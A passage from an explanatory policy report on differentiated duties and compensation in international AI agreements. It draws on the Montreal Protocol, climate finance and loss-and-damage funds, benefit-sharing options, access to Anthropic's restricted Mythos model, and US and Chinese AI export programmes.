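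A developing country of 50 million people could therefore qualify if it used less than 15,000 tonnes a year. One that used more had to follow the same timetable as the rich countries. The original 1987 wording, also in UNEP's *Article 5*, required countries to stay within 0.3 kilograms per person during the delay, so poor countries could use more of the chemicals for a while but couldn't replace the rich countries as heavy users.

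Developed countries had to stop making and using CFCs by 1996, apart from a few essential uses, and developing countries by 2010. The gap was longer than ten years because the developed countries brought their deadline forward from 2000.

Rich countries also pay into the Multilateral Fund, which they replenish every three years. It covers agreed incremental costs, meaning the extra cost of complying. Suppose a refrigerator factory has to spend $2 million on new equipment. It would have spent $0.5 million replacing old machines anyway, and the safer chemical adds $0.2 million to its running costs during the changeover:

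$2 million − $0.5 million + $0.2 million = $1.7 million

The fund would pay the $1.7 million, but not for the rest of the factory's modernisation. If the money failed to arrive, a developing country could notify the other parties that this left it unable to comply, and they could not start proceedings against it while they considered the case.

The sums are modest for a programme of this size. IISD's *Ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges* reports that the parties agreed in 2023 on the largest replenishment so far, just under $1 billion. In July 2026 the Multilateral Fund approved $111 million of projects in 93 countries, according to its *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026). UNEP reports estimates of $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion for 2027–2029.

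Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol also gave countries a reason to join, because it barred members from trading the controlled chemicals with non-members. But members could still import from a non-member if they found that it fully complied with the rules (Gesetzblatt der DDR, East Germany's law gazette, 1989). An AI agreement with a similar exception would let a country buy chips without joining if it met the same safety standards.

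Every UN member state has joined the Montreal Protocol, and the parties have phased out nearly 99% of the chemicals it bans. The ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over much of the world and by 2066 over Antarctica, according to *Montreal Protocol*.

Different deadlines were only part of the reason the Montreal Protocol worked. A small number of companies made most CFCs, substitutes became available fairly quickly, and the United States supported the treaty. Cheating was also detectable. In 2018 scientists noticed from air samples that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the authorities acted. Air samples can't reveal a secret training run, so an AI agreement would depend more on inspectors.

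The protocol has a problem similar to Kyoto's. Countries could no longer use the consumption test to qualify for the developing group after 1999, but those that had already qualified kept their status, and Singapore, Qatar and China still belong to it. The parties partly corrected for this in 2016, when they limited the greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs and set three timetables instead of two. Most rich countries began cutting their use in 2019, most developing countries had to freeze theirs in 2024, and a group that includes India and the Gulf states has until 2028 to do so.

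### Who wants CBDR for AI

*Common but Different Futures* (Ray, 2022) was an early call to apply an overhauled version of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) to emissions from AI. Ray's reason was that a few countries have most of the computing industry and could set the rules for everyone else.

Two civil-society coalitions made a broader demand of the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. The Global Digital Justice Forum, with 45 organisations, and the Global South Alliance, with 26 (CADE, *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*, 2026), called on it to apply common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) to international cooperation on AI. In their statement, which CIPESA (2026) published in full, they argue that rules on trade, tax and intellectual property transfer wealth from developing countries to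 rich ones. As a remedy, they want global commitments to fund AI infrastructure and models led by developing countries. They separately propose a public computing facility for researchers from those countries.

The coalitions are asking for money and capacity, not exemptions from safety rules. They also want a worldwide moratorium on selling and using certain high-risk systems, including spyware and remote biometric recognition, with no exception for developing countries. The statement doesn't specify which countries should pay or how much.

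The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) focuses more on duties. The conference is a Beijing-based international organisation, and researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Cambridge led the work. They complain that developing countries bear heavy compliance burdens but have little influence over decisions. They would set each country's responsibilities by its level of development, technological capacity and "governance foundation", roughly the strength of its institutions. Leading developers would be responsible for assessing the risks of frontier models, and the people affected would have a right to supervise them.

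These criteria are sensible, but the proposal gives them no thresholds or weights. China could claim light duties based on its income per person, while its technological capacity would put it among the leaders. The proposal also cites the WTO's special treatment of developing countries as a model, but WTO members generally decide for themselves whether they are developing. China has long said that it is, although in 2025 it promised not to seek such treatment in new negotiations.

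### What carries over to AI

Countries' past contributions to the problem are a much weaker reason for unequal duties in AI than in climate policy. Old emissions are still warming the planet, but past training runs have left more capability and wealth than lasting danger, except where they produced harmful open-weight models.

It would be better to assign duties according to whose current training creates the risk. Today those duties would fall on the United States and China, and they would fall on India if its companies took the lead in 2035. The argument from capacity also applies almost unchanged, since countries with the richest developers and the best engineers can do more testing and help others comply.

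The case for exempting latecomers from limits is also weaker for AI than for climate. A climate treaty can exempt countries that produce 5% of the world's emissions, and the other 95% can still fall. But if an AI treaty exempts one small country from a limit on dangerous training, a single laboratory there might cause the catastrophe the limit was meant to prevent. The World Internet Conference itself warns in its proposal that a regulatory gap in any one country could become a global risk.

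The number of chips involved can be small. Under the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in the draft by Scher and colleagues, the number of H100s needed to reach it in 100 days, running at 40% of their peak, is:

10²⁴ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 289

At $30,000 each, these would cost about $9 million, which almost any government could afford. Even if no local developer wanted to do such a training run, an American company could move its training to the exempt country. If leaders keep older models above the limit, that is a reason to remove or offset their advantage, not to let more countries train dangerous models.

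Reporting and inspection leave more room for different treatment. The International Atomic Energy Agency has long let countries with very little nuclear material suspend most of the usual reporting and inspections. In 2005 its board decided that this left too large a gap and changed the terms for new agreements, so that every country had to declare what it held and let inspectors visit. An AI agreement could start with the stricter version. A country with few chips might send a one-page declaration each year, while the United States reported every large cluster and training run.

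Choosing which countries qualify is harder, because the Montreal test would misclassify some countries. The world has roughly 2.1 H100-equivalents per thousand people and China has about 1.2, so a cut-off at the world average would give China a delay, although Chinese companies train some of the strongest models. If Malaysia hosted 100,000 H100s, it would have nearly three per thousand people and get no delay, even if American companies owned all the chips. The test also does not measure how much compute a single developer can bring together, which matters more for safety than the national total.

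A better test would be whether any site or group of linked sites in the country could carry out a run above the treaty's limit within a year. Officials would have to repeat the test every year and give a country some notice before it lost its lighter terms. The test would put China in the same group as the United States, which might make the treaty easier to get through the Senate.

The delay should be much shorter than Montreal's. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, then after ten years the same ability will need about 1/59,000 as much compute. By then, a site too small to matter when the delay began could be dangerous. Two years might be enough to hire staff and install equipment.

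Paying for compliance would also work well for AI restrictions. A fund could cover the monitoring equipment, security and staff that inspections require, but not the data centre itself. It should not pay an American cloud company's costs merely because the company's chips are in Johor. If the promised money were late, a poor country could report later, as the Montreal Protocol in effect allows, but the limit on dangerous training would have to stay in force.

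| AI duty | Can it differ between countries? | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Yes, in detail and deadline, but every country makes a basic declaration | Could any site or linked group of sites carry out a run above the limit within a year? |
| Inspection | Yes, in frequency, but inspectors can visit any country | How large and how secure is the site, whoever owns it? |
| Chip tracking | Only in who pays and how soon tracking covers older chips, because untracked chips could move to the weakest country | Can the country afford the equipment and staff? |
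| Training limits | No. Any exception must be open to all countries on the same safety terms | Does the planned run meet the same safeguards everywhere? |
| Funding | Yes, from large contributions to none, with some countries receiving money | How rich is the country, and how much frontier training do its companies do? |

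## Deciding who pays compensation and how much

Countries have to agree on what compensation for an AI restriction should cover before they can argue over who pays. A latecomer could ask for the income it loses, the cost of complying, or part of the advantage that leaders keep, and different countries would gain from each.

### What the money is for

Countries that were about to use the technology forgo the most income. On the illustrative assumptions used earlier, the November 2026 chip rule costs Malaysia about RM7 billion of local income. It costs Chad almost nothing, so Chad has almost no claim to compensation for forgone income.

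Compliance costs are smaller but more widespread. Malaysian officials, for example, now have to inform data centres and trace re-exports. Under a treaty with inspections, even a country with a few hundred chips would need someone to keep records and receive inspectors.

The leaders' advantage is harder to allocate. In the earlier example, a company earned an extra $4 billion a year because a cap kept rivals from training competing models. Would-be rivals in India lose sales, and customers everywhere may pay higher prices. A bank in Ghana could therefore have a claim as a customer, even though no Ghanaian company would have trained a large model. But a fund that counted the Indian companies' lost sales as both forgone income and part of the leaders' advantage would pay India twice for the same loss.

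A leading country might argue that it owes India nothing for cancelling a training run that could have endangered people abroad, since governments don't usually compensate factories when they ban asbestos. This argument is good if every country has to stop, but much weaker if the leading country keeps equally large models in service, because India then gives up something that the leading country still has.

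The reply also fails when a broad rule restricts harmless activity, such as running a Malaysian data centre that serves only local customers. That case is more like a government taking land to build a road, where it pays the landowner even if the road is fully justified. But if a restriction has no good justification, it should be lifted. Paying compensation instead would let a rich country buy the right to treat others unfairly.

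### Compensation, aid and payment for joining

Compensation makes up for a loss the payer is responsible for, so the amount depends on the size of the loss. Aid depends on need, regardless of who caused it. The size of a payment for joining a treaty depends on bargaining strength, because the leading country has to offer enough to persuade the latecomer to sign.

Malaysia would probably gain the most from compensation, and Chad from aid. The United Arab Emirates could demand a lot for joining, because it has the money to build large data centres outside the treaty. A fund that paid countries only for signing could therefore send most of its money to one of the richest latecomers.

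A payment can serve several purposes, but whether the parties call it aid or compensation affects how easily a government can stop it later. A government can cut aid when its budget is tight, whereas it still owes compensation. Rich countries have been careful about this distinction in climate talks. Under the 2015 decision that adopted the Paris Agreement, the agreement's article on loss and damage provides no basis for liability or compensation. If an AI treaty had a similar clause, a leading country could stop paying without breaking the treaty, while latecomers would still have to obey the restriction.

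### Making those who caused the problem pay

Under the polluter-pays principle, whoever causes a problem should pay for it. The philosopher Henry Shue argued in *Global Environment and International Inequality* (1999) that a party that gained an unfair advantage by imposing burdens on others without their consent should carry extra burdens until equality is restored. Eric Neumayer argued in *In Defence of Historical Accountability for Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2000) that people should have an equal opportunity to use the atmosphere wherever and whenever they live, so countries that emitted a lot in the past should be allowed to emit less now. Simon Caney accepted a version of the principle in 2005 but thought it left gaps, because some polluters did not know they were causing harm and many are dead.

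The usual objection to making past emitters pay is that they didn't know they were causing harm. A mill owner in 1850, for example, had no idea that coal smoke would warm the planet. Shue replies that making people pay for damage is different from punishing them. Someone who accidentally breaks a neighbour's window deserves no punishment but should still pay for the glass.

One objection to charging people for pollution by earlier generations is that they had no say in it. A common answer is that states and companies outlive their members and inherit debts as well as assets. Caney finds this unsatisfactory because living individuals still pay for other people's choices.

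Both objections are weak for AI. The companies that trained the leading models are still in business, and many of the people who made the decisions still work there. Some of them gave the warnings themselves, as Altman did in 2015.

A better objection from AI developers is that most of the feared harm has not happened. Nobody can charge a company for a pandemic that its model might one day help cause. But under the principle the OECD adopted in 1972, polluters should pay for preventing and controlling pollution, whether or not damage has already occurred. By the same reasoning, if large training runs create a danger that requires a cap and inspectors, the companies doing those runs should cover the cost of both. That cost includes any loss the cap causes in India, which is real even if the catastrophe never happens.

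Who counts as the polluter depends on why the restriction exists. If it caps dangerous training, the polluters are the frontier developers. If the US restricts chips to stay ahead of China, it has chosen to impose a cost on Malaysia for its own benefit, so the US should pay. If Malaysian officials had tolerated smuggling, Malaysia would share responsibility for the licences and have a weaker claim to compensation, though an honest Malaysian operator could still reasonably complain.

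### Making those who gain pay

Edward Page proposed in *Distributing the Burdens of Climate Change* (2008) that countries could pay in proportion to what they have gained from the activities that caused climate change. Daniel Butt had argued in *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007) that innocent people who benefit from a wrong can owe something to its victims. This beneficiary-pays principle can apply even when the polluters are dead, because living people have the wealth that came from the pollution.

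Critics reply that people often can't avoid benefiting from a wrong. In an example by the philosopher Robert Fullinwider, a man pays a company to resurface his driveway, but an enemy secretly changes the instructions and the workers resurface the driveway of the man's neighbour instead. Fullinwider doubts that the neighbour, who has gained from a wrong, owes anything. The neighbour never asked for the work and may not have wanted it at that price.

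An office worker in Ohio whose AI service is slightly better because of export controls is in much the same position as the neighbour. An American cloud company is in a different position if the licence exemption lets it win a customer from a Malaysian competitor, because it has chosen to take the business and can hand over part of the profit without ending up worse off than before. Chipmakers may not benefit at all, since the controls reduce their sales.

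Butt's argument also requires a wrong, and a well-justified cap may not be one. The wrong would then lie in the cap's unequal terms, such as letting leading countries keep models that others may not train. The principle should therefore apply only to the advantage that some countries gain over others. A cap that prevents a catastrophe benefits everyone, so if every benefit counted, even Chad would owe compensation.

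Measuring that advantage is the main practical difficulty. A developer with high revenue can still report no profit because it is spending heavily on its next model, and a multinational can move profits between countries.

### Making those who can afford it pay

Under the ability-to-pay principle, the rich should pay because they can most easily afford to, whether or not they caused the problem. Shue defends it alongside his principle about contribution to the problem. In *Climate Change and the Duties of the Advantaged* (2010), Caney applies it to costs that polluters cannot fairly be made to pay, and would ask more of those whose wealth came about unjustly.

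The standard objection is that this penalises success. Suppose two countries start out equally rich, and one invests its income while the other spends it. Forty years later, the first has to pay more only because it was prudent. Supporters answer that income tax has the same effect and that few people consider all income tax unfair.

The objection is stronger for AI than for climate change. Climate negotiators have to find someone else to pay for the emissions of people who died long ago, but AI companies can pay for the consequences of their own decisions. Japan could reasonably ask why its taxpayers should compensate India for an exemption that mainly benefits companies in California.

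The ability-to-pay principle is more useful for funding aid to countries such as Chad, whose lack of electricity or engineers has nothing to do with the restriction. It can also protect poor contributors. If an Indian company reached the frontier, it should pay from its own income, without the Indian government taxing poor households.

### A $10 billion fund

Suppose a treaty sets up a fund of $10 billion a year. The table divides the bill among the four illustrative blocs used earlier, where the leader and follower roughly represent the United States and China. Each bloc's share of compute is a rough measure of its contribution to the danger. The shares of AI profit are assumptions: 80% for the leader, 12% for the follower, 8% for other rich countries and nothing for latecomers. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

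| Bloc | By compute | By AI profit | By income above $20,000 a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 7.5 | 8.0 | 5.6 |
| Follower | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Other rich countries | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4.4 |
| Latecomers | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The last column counts only the income above $20,000 a person, using each bloc's average. The leader has 0.35 billion people and an income of $30 trillion:

$30 trillion − (0.35 billion × $20,000) = $23 trillion

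The same calculation gives $18 trillion for the other rich countries. The follower and the latecomers have average incomes below $20,000, so they owe nothing. The leader's bill is therefore:

$10 billion × 23 ÷ (23 + 18) = $5.6 billion

The leader pays the most under every rule because it has the most compute, the most profit and a high income. The choice of rule makes a much bigger proportional difference to the other two paying blocs. The follower has plenty of compute but a modest average income, so it pays nothing under ability to pay. The other rich countries have high incomes and little compute, so switching to that rule raises their bill more than fivefold. China would therefore have good reason to prefer ability to pay, while Europe and Japan would prefer either of the other rules.

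The follower's zero depends on using averages. Suppose the richest tenth of its people earn $60,000 each on average, all of them above $20,000, and everyone else earns less than that. Those 140 million people have $5.6 trillion above the threshold. If the other blocs' figures stay the same, the follower now owes:

$10 billion × 5.6 ÷ (41 + 5.6) = $1.2 billion

That happens to equal what China would pay if bills were based on AI profit, so counting rich individuals removes much of China's reason to argue for one rule over another.

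Under the compute rule, latecomers would pay $0.2 billion toward their own compensation, which makes little sense. Part of that amount comes from counting chips by location instead of by owner.

A sensible division would start with the companies that do frontier training or gain from others' exclusion, and ask rich countries in general only for aid. The United States could start with the revenue from its 25% tariff on licensed chips bound for China, which may have raised about $600 million so far. That money comes directly from the controls, and nobody has to estimate it.

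### How large the fund should be

The $10 billion is only an example, and the method for choosing the real figure matters as much as the method for dividing it. In principle, compensation should equal the growth that latecomers lose, but that loss would be hard to measure. Latecomers' combined income in the illustration is $25 trillion, so a restriction that reduced it by 0.01% would cost them $2.5 billion a year, and one that reduced it by 0.1% would cost $25 billion. Economists couldn't reliably distinguish either effect from normal fluctuations in income. They would also have to guess how much income a catastrophe would have destroyed without the restriction.

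Documented losses are easier to compensate. A Malaysian operator with 1,000 chips on order and a signed customer can show how much it lost by waiting 90 days for a licence, which was $4.3 million in the earlier example. A claims office could cover such losses, but it would miss projects that people never proposed, and large companies with good lawyers would probably get most of the money.

A treaty could instead pay agreed incremental costs, as the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund does. If 120 countries each needed $5 million a year for inspectors, records and monitoring equipment, the total would be:

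120 × $5 million = $600 million

Accountants can check such figures, and donors know roughly what they are committing to. But this method leaves out forgone income and the leaders' advantage, so Malaysia would be compensated for its paperwork but not for its lost business.

Funding compensation with a fixed share of AI revenue avoids the need to estimate anyone's loss. A 2% fee on $500 billion of revenue would raise $10 billion, and the fund would grow if the leaders' advantage made them richer. Revenue is also harder to hide than profit. However, the companies could raise prices to cover the fee. If latecomers provided a tenth of the revenue and the companies passed on the whole fee, latecomers would pay $1 billion of their own compensation. Exempting sales to poorer countries would solve much of this problem.

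The best combination is probably to pay compliance costs in full, because they are easy to verify, and use a revenue fee for the rest. The fee's percentage would be a political choice, but negotiators could at least openly argue about one number instead of relying on rival economic models.

### The UN's proposals for AI

The only global AI fund the UN has proposed would be much smaller. In *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), UN Secretary-General António Guterres suggested a Global Fund for AI with an initial commitment of $1 billion to $3 billion. Over two to four years, it would help a group of countries with almost no AI capacity acquire basic skills, compute, data and models.

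Giving money first to the countries least ready for AI would be aid, not compensation. Those countries are mostly least developed countries, landlocked states and small islands. Malaysia and India have more to lose from chip controls and training caps, but they would probably get little or nothing.

All contributions would be voluntary. Besides governments and philanthropies, Guterres hoped that large technology platforms would donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of relevant transactions. To raise $3 billion at those rates, they would need transactions worth:

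$3 billion ÷ 0.0005 = $6 trillion

$3 billion ÷ 0.0001 = $30 trillion

Most of the biggest platforms would have to take part, and any that refused would save money. The United Nations report compares the idea to an airline ticket charge that has raised over $2.5 billion for the health agency Unitaid since 2006, or about $130 million a year. In France the charge is a tax that passengers can't refuse, so the example is better evidence for a small compulsory fee than for donations.

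Another option in the report addresses the problem of slow payment. Donor governments made legally binding promises to the vaccine alliance Gavi lasting 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank turned those promises into bonds. Investors paid at once, and the donors' later payments go to repay them. This nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years. If governments bound themselves to pay $300 million a year for ten years and investors wanted 4% interest, an AI fund could raise:

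$300 million × 8.11 = $2.4 billion

It could spend that money immediately but would pay about $600 million in interest over the decade. The method works only if the promises are binding, because investors won't lend against them otherwise.

Guterres has so far relied mainly on appeals. UN News (2026) reports that in New Delhi in February 2026 he set a $3 billion target for a Global AI Fund, which he called "less than one per cent" of one technology company's annual revenue. That is about 56 cents for each of the 5.4 billion people in the illustrative latecomer bloc. Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund* reports that he said in July he would soon present recommendations for the fund.

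In November a special summit on AI safety in Barbados ended with a call for governments, companies and foundations to invest more in the Global South's AI capacity. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) mentions no sum. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly pledged money to the Global Fund for AI, and its main advocate leaves office at the end of the month (allAfrica, 2026).

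Governments have announced larger sums elsewhere, including a $60 billion AI fund for Africa that a 2025 summit in Rwanda resolved to create. But Guterres warned that several such announcements came without a clear source of money. He also calculated that even if the fund reached all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable states outside Africa might still have no support.

### Promises and payments in climate finance

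Climate negotiators have more experience turning promises into money. In 2022 governments agreed to create the Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage, which is meant to help developing countries recover from floods, droughts, rising seas and other climate harm. They pledged about $661 million when it opened in 2023, but added only about $144 million over the next two years, according to Climate Funds Update (2026). Contributions are voluntary, and governments never agreed on how to replenish the fund.

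Figures for May 2026 in the Loss and Damage Collaboration's *From plans to action* show that much of the pledged money has been slow to arrive. *Loss & Damage Fund* (Palmuu, 2026) gives the value of the first requests for help, and ActionAid USA's *Starved for Resources* (2026) reports that none of the money had reached affected communities by mid-July.

| Stage, May to July 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
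| Requested by developing countries | $2.8 billion |
| Pledged by 27 contributors | $822 million |
| Covered by signed agreements | $592 million |
| Paid into the fund | $456 million |
| Paid out to affected communities | Nothing |

If every contributor had paid in full, the fund would still have had only 29% of what countries requested. Some contributors have agreed to pay as late as 2028, but Palmuu reports that the fund could run out of money by the end of 2027, and that developed countries rejected a proposal for a pledging event in 2026. Contributors may also cut pledges they have signed, as the United Kingdom did in 2026 when it halved its pledge to another fund, the Green Climate Fund.

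Floods in Nepal on 26 August were the loss-and-damage fund's first emergency. Eight weeks later, its board set aside about $20 million, or about 0.4% of the $4.71 billion that Nepal's government estimated as the minimum cost of recovery. Nepal also had to submit a proposal and wait for the board to approve it, according to *FRLD Responds to Nepal Floods* (2026), a press release from Fill The Fund, a campaign that wants rich countries to pay more.

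The fund's chief executive, Ibrahim Cheikh Diong, said in November that it had to go "from being ridiculous to being relevant" (PINA, *Global Loss and Damage Fund Chief assures Pacific of real financial action*, 2026). At that month's climate conference in Turkey, developing countries wanted a clear statement that rich countries should provide new money. The final text dropped even a mention of "adequate and predictable resources", according to *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance* (Hong, 2026). New Zealand argued that it was too early to give more guidance because the fund's board had not yet approved any of the first requests.

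Donors' reluctance explains only part of the delay. ActionAid USA blames much of it on the World Bank's arrangements for hosting the fund, and a new institution needs time to write its rules. But a latecomer asked to accept an AI cap in 2027 would still have good reason to doubt a promise that money will arrive in 2030.

An automatic source of money can help, but its income can fall if the market it draws on shrinks. The Adaptation Fund, which pays for projects such as flood defences, missed its $300 million annual target for pledges in 2023, 2024 and 2025, according to Thwaites's *Climate Funds Pledge Tracker* (2026). It also receives 2% of the proceeds from carbon trading under the Kyoto Protocol. That share has raised $222 million without pledges, compared with the $1.9 billion donors have pledged over the fund's lifetime. The share was small, and it depended on a carbon market that collapsed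 in the 2010s. A fee on AI revenue would draw on a much larger market, at least for now.

An AI treaty could also tie compensation to something the leaders want to keep, by letting a company sell access to a model above the training limit only while its fees were up to date. If the company stopped paying, it would lose this exemption, but the limit on dangerous training would still apply to everyone. This would give latecomers some protection against nonpayment without requiring them to threaten a dangerous training run of their own. The leaders' governments would still have to enforce the rule against their own companies, so latecomers should ask for the first year or two of payments before the limit takes effect.

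## Choosing what latecomers receive: money, computing power or models

Leaders could compensate latecomers with money, chips, computing time, the use of their models, the models themselves or training for engineers. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) uses "benefit sharing" for any effort to speed up other countries' access to the economic and social benefits of AI.

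An offer has value only if it adds to what the receiving country would have had anyway. Dennis and colleagues warn that benefit sharing may be redundant, because free chatbots and downloadable models already reach most countries. Ghana would gain nothing if a leading AI country promised it "access to AI" and delivered a chatbot that Ghanaians already use.

### What each option provides

Money is the most flexible option, because a government can spend it on power lines as easily as on AI. It could come from a Windfall Clause, under which an AI company pledges part of its profits above a very high threshold, or from a public fund that buys shares in AI companies and pays out the dividends. The fund would earn more as the industry grew, so it would partly insure poor countries against the risk that AI widens inequality. But money does little for a company that cannot get a licence to buy chips.

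Leaders can share computing power by handing over chips or by paying for time on a cloud service. At an illustrative $2 an hour, 100 H100s for a year would cost:

100 × $2 × 8,760 hours ≈ $1.75 million

Running at 40% of their peak, they would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations. This is less than half of what training DeepSeek-V3 required, but a university could use it to adapt existing models to local languages more than a hundred times. A cloud company can adjust or stop the service at any time and check usage patterns for signs of dangerous training.

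People can use a model that stays on the developer's computers through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets local programmers build products on it. This is quick to set up but can be expensive to use. In early 2025 a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month worldwide, which Dennis and colleagues put at a fifth or more of average income in low-income countries. Developers could charge less there, but customers elsewhere might disguise their location to get the lower price.

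A country that has downloaded a model's weights can keep using them if the developer goes bankrupt or the developer's government changes policy. Each copy costs the developer almost nothing, apart from lost sales. But a country without its own chips may have to rent a foreign cloud to run a large model, and then it depends on the cloud company instead of the developer.

Skills last longest, but people can take them abroad. Dennis and colleagues cite a report that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India in 2022 stayed there, so a training programme also needs to create jobs at home.

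| Option | What the recipient can do | Cost to the giver | Can the giver withdraw it? | Added security risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Buy whatever it needs most, if sellers may supply it | The full sum | Future payments only | Low, unless it pays for dangerous AI |
| Cloud computing time | Adapt, run or train models | Chip time it could have sold | Yes, at once | Moderate, but the provider can monitor use |
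| Chips | The same, under its own control | The chips, and some of its lead | Rarely, though it can stop repairs and replacements | Higher, because owners can resell or repurpose them |
| Use through an app or API | Use a finished model and build products on it | Computing cost of each answer | Yes, at once | Depends on the model and its safeguards |
| Downloadable weights | Run, study and change the model | Lost sales and secrecy | No | Highest for a dangerous model, because users can remove safeguards |
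| Skills | Choose, adapt and eventually build AI | Teachers, grants and possible new competitors | No | Low for most courses, higher for advanced training methods |

The options also depend on one another. Chips are of little use without engineers, and an online model can't help people without internet access. Only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa used the internet in 2023, and a study of the region found that 47% of urban residents had access, compared with 12% of rural residents. Dennis and colleagues therefore recommend starting with basic digital infrastructure and applications for health, education and farming, which are useful and carry little risk.

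### Who got Claude Mythos

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could repair their own software first. The programme began with roughly 50 partners, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

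The banks known to have early access to Mythos were American. JPMorgan Chase was the only one Anthropic had named, and Bank of America was also testing the model, according to Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic to offer Mythos AI access to European banks soon* (2026). Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) reports that the Indian payment companies Razorpay, Pine Labs and One97, which owns Paytm, asked to test the model on their own systems. Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, said that all institutions should have access, to keep competition fair and reduce the risk of misuse, according to Retail Banker International. GARP (2026) reports that British banks were still trying to arrange access at the end of May.

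On 2 June Anthropic announced that it would add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. It did not list the countries, but TelecomLive's *India gets access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos Claude under Project Glasswing* reports that India was among them.

Ten days later the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Mythos 5 and its more restricted public version, Fable 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone the same day, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It believed officials were worried about a way round Fable's safeguards, and argued that other public models could find the same minor flaws. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers, including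 the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept the older preview, while the EU's cybersecurity agency was cut off.

Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned only for some American organisations, while Anthropic negotiated with the government over its other partners, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic redeploys Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US lifts export curbs*. By November, security teams could apply to use the newer Mythos 5.2 through a verification programme.

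### Misuse against protection

Restricting a model like Mythos can be justified, because each new user is another place from which it could leak. Suppose each organisation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of letting an attacker use the model. The chance of at least one such leak is:

200 organisations: 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰ ≈ 2%

100,000 organisations: 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995%

The leak rate is invented, but it shows why a developer might begin with a short list. It doesn't explain why the list should be mostly American. If an Indian payment company is as secure as an American bank, replacing the bank with the payment company doesn't change the risk.

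Anthropic can reply that the list protected people in many other countries. Many of the organisations it added in June write software that others rely on, and the first partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws. If Cisco fixes a flaw in its routers, a bank in Nairobi that uses them is safer once it installs the update. But the update doesn't fix software the bank wrote itself, which is why the Indian companies wanted to run their own tests.

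Anthropic estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by this measure is a sensible way to protect the most people with a short list, but it favours large countries. Rwanda has about 14 million people, so an attack could stop every payment in the country and still affect far fewer than 100 million people. A fairer list would reserve some places for systems that most of a small country depends on.

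Delay also leaves organisations less time to prepare. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. An organisation that waited half a year for access could lose most of that time. Meanwhile it could scan its code with a weaker public model, or let a trusted agency run Mythos on its behalf, though the agency would have to see its code.

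Price is a smaller obstacle for a bank. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Suppose a bank has 10 million lines of code, at ten tokens a line, and the model reads it all once and writes a tenth as much:

100 × $8 + 10 × $40 = $1,200

Even a hundred passes would cost only $120,000, though the bank would also have to pay engineers to check and repair what the model found. A government that wants to help banks in poor countries should therefore spend its money on those engineers and on getting the banks through Anthropic's vetting.

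### What the United States offers

On 16 November 2026, BIS issued its licensing rule for Malaysia and four other countries. The same day, its parent agency, the US Commerce Department, named 33 groups of companies that will sell American AI abroad. Stan (2026) explains in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that each group had to offer a complete package of hardware, data services, models, security and applications. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", and the scheme was previously called the American AI Exports Program. American diplomats will present the packages to foreign buyers as a menu, and chosen packages get faster export-control reviews and priority referrals for federal loans.

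Buyers pay for these packages, and the International Trade Administration says the programme is meant to extend American leadership and reduce other countries' dependence on adversaries' AI. Buyers can choose a single layer of a package. But Just Security's *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026) finds that full packages are meant to make it harder for customers to switch to Chinese suppliers later, and that foreign governments have little say in what the packages contain.

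The programme could still be valuable to a country such as Thailand, because a faster review shortens the wait for a licence. But the US created that wait. If a Thai company gets its chips sooner by buying an approved American package, part of what it receives is relief from an American rule, which shouldn't count as compensation for that rule.

An article in Just Security proposes letting the foreign buyer describe what it needs and then choose among competing American bids. This would suit latecomers better than a fixed menu. It would also help show whether the programme adds to what American companies would sell anyway, which is unclear because its first advertised project was a data centre in South Korea, a rich ally they already supplied.

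### What China offers

China's most useful offer is its companies' open-weight models. Lawfare reports that their share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, grew from less than 2% in late 2024 to about 61% among its top models in 2026. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers, so the figure doesn't measure use by schools or ministries, but it is good evidence that programmers find the models worth using.

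Neither the company nor the Chinese government can switch off a downloaded copy of a model, but they can stop releasing new versions. A model may also reflect Chinese censorship on political subjects, so anyone adopting one for public services should test it for censorship and security flaws.

The Chinese government offers infrastructure and training too. Just Security expects China to combine the chips it can export with other technology and state support that American companies struggle to match. A country that bought this package would depend on China for maintenance and replacements, much as it would depend on the United States if it bought American technology. In September 2024, China also presented a plan at the UN that includes AI courses and seminars for developing countries. These build skills without tying a country to one supplier, unless they teach only Chinese products.

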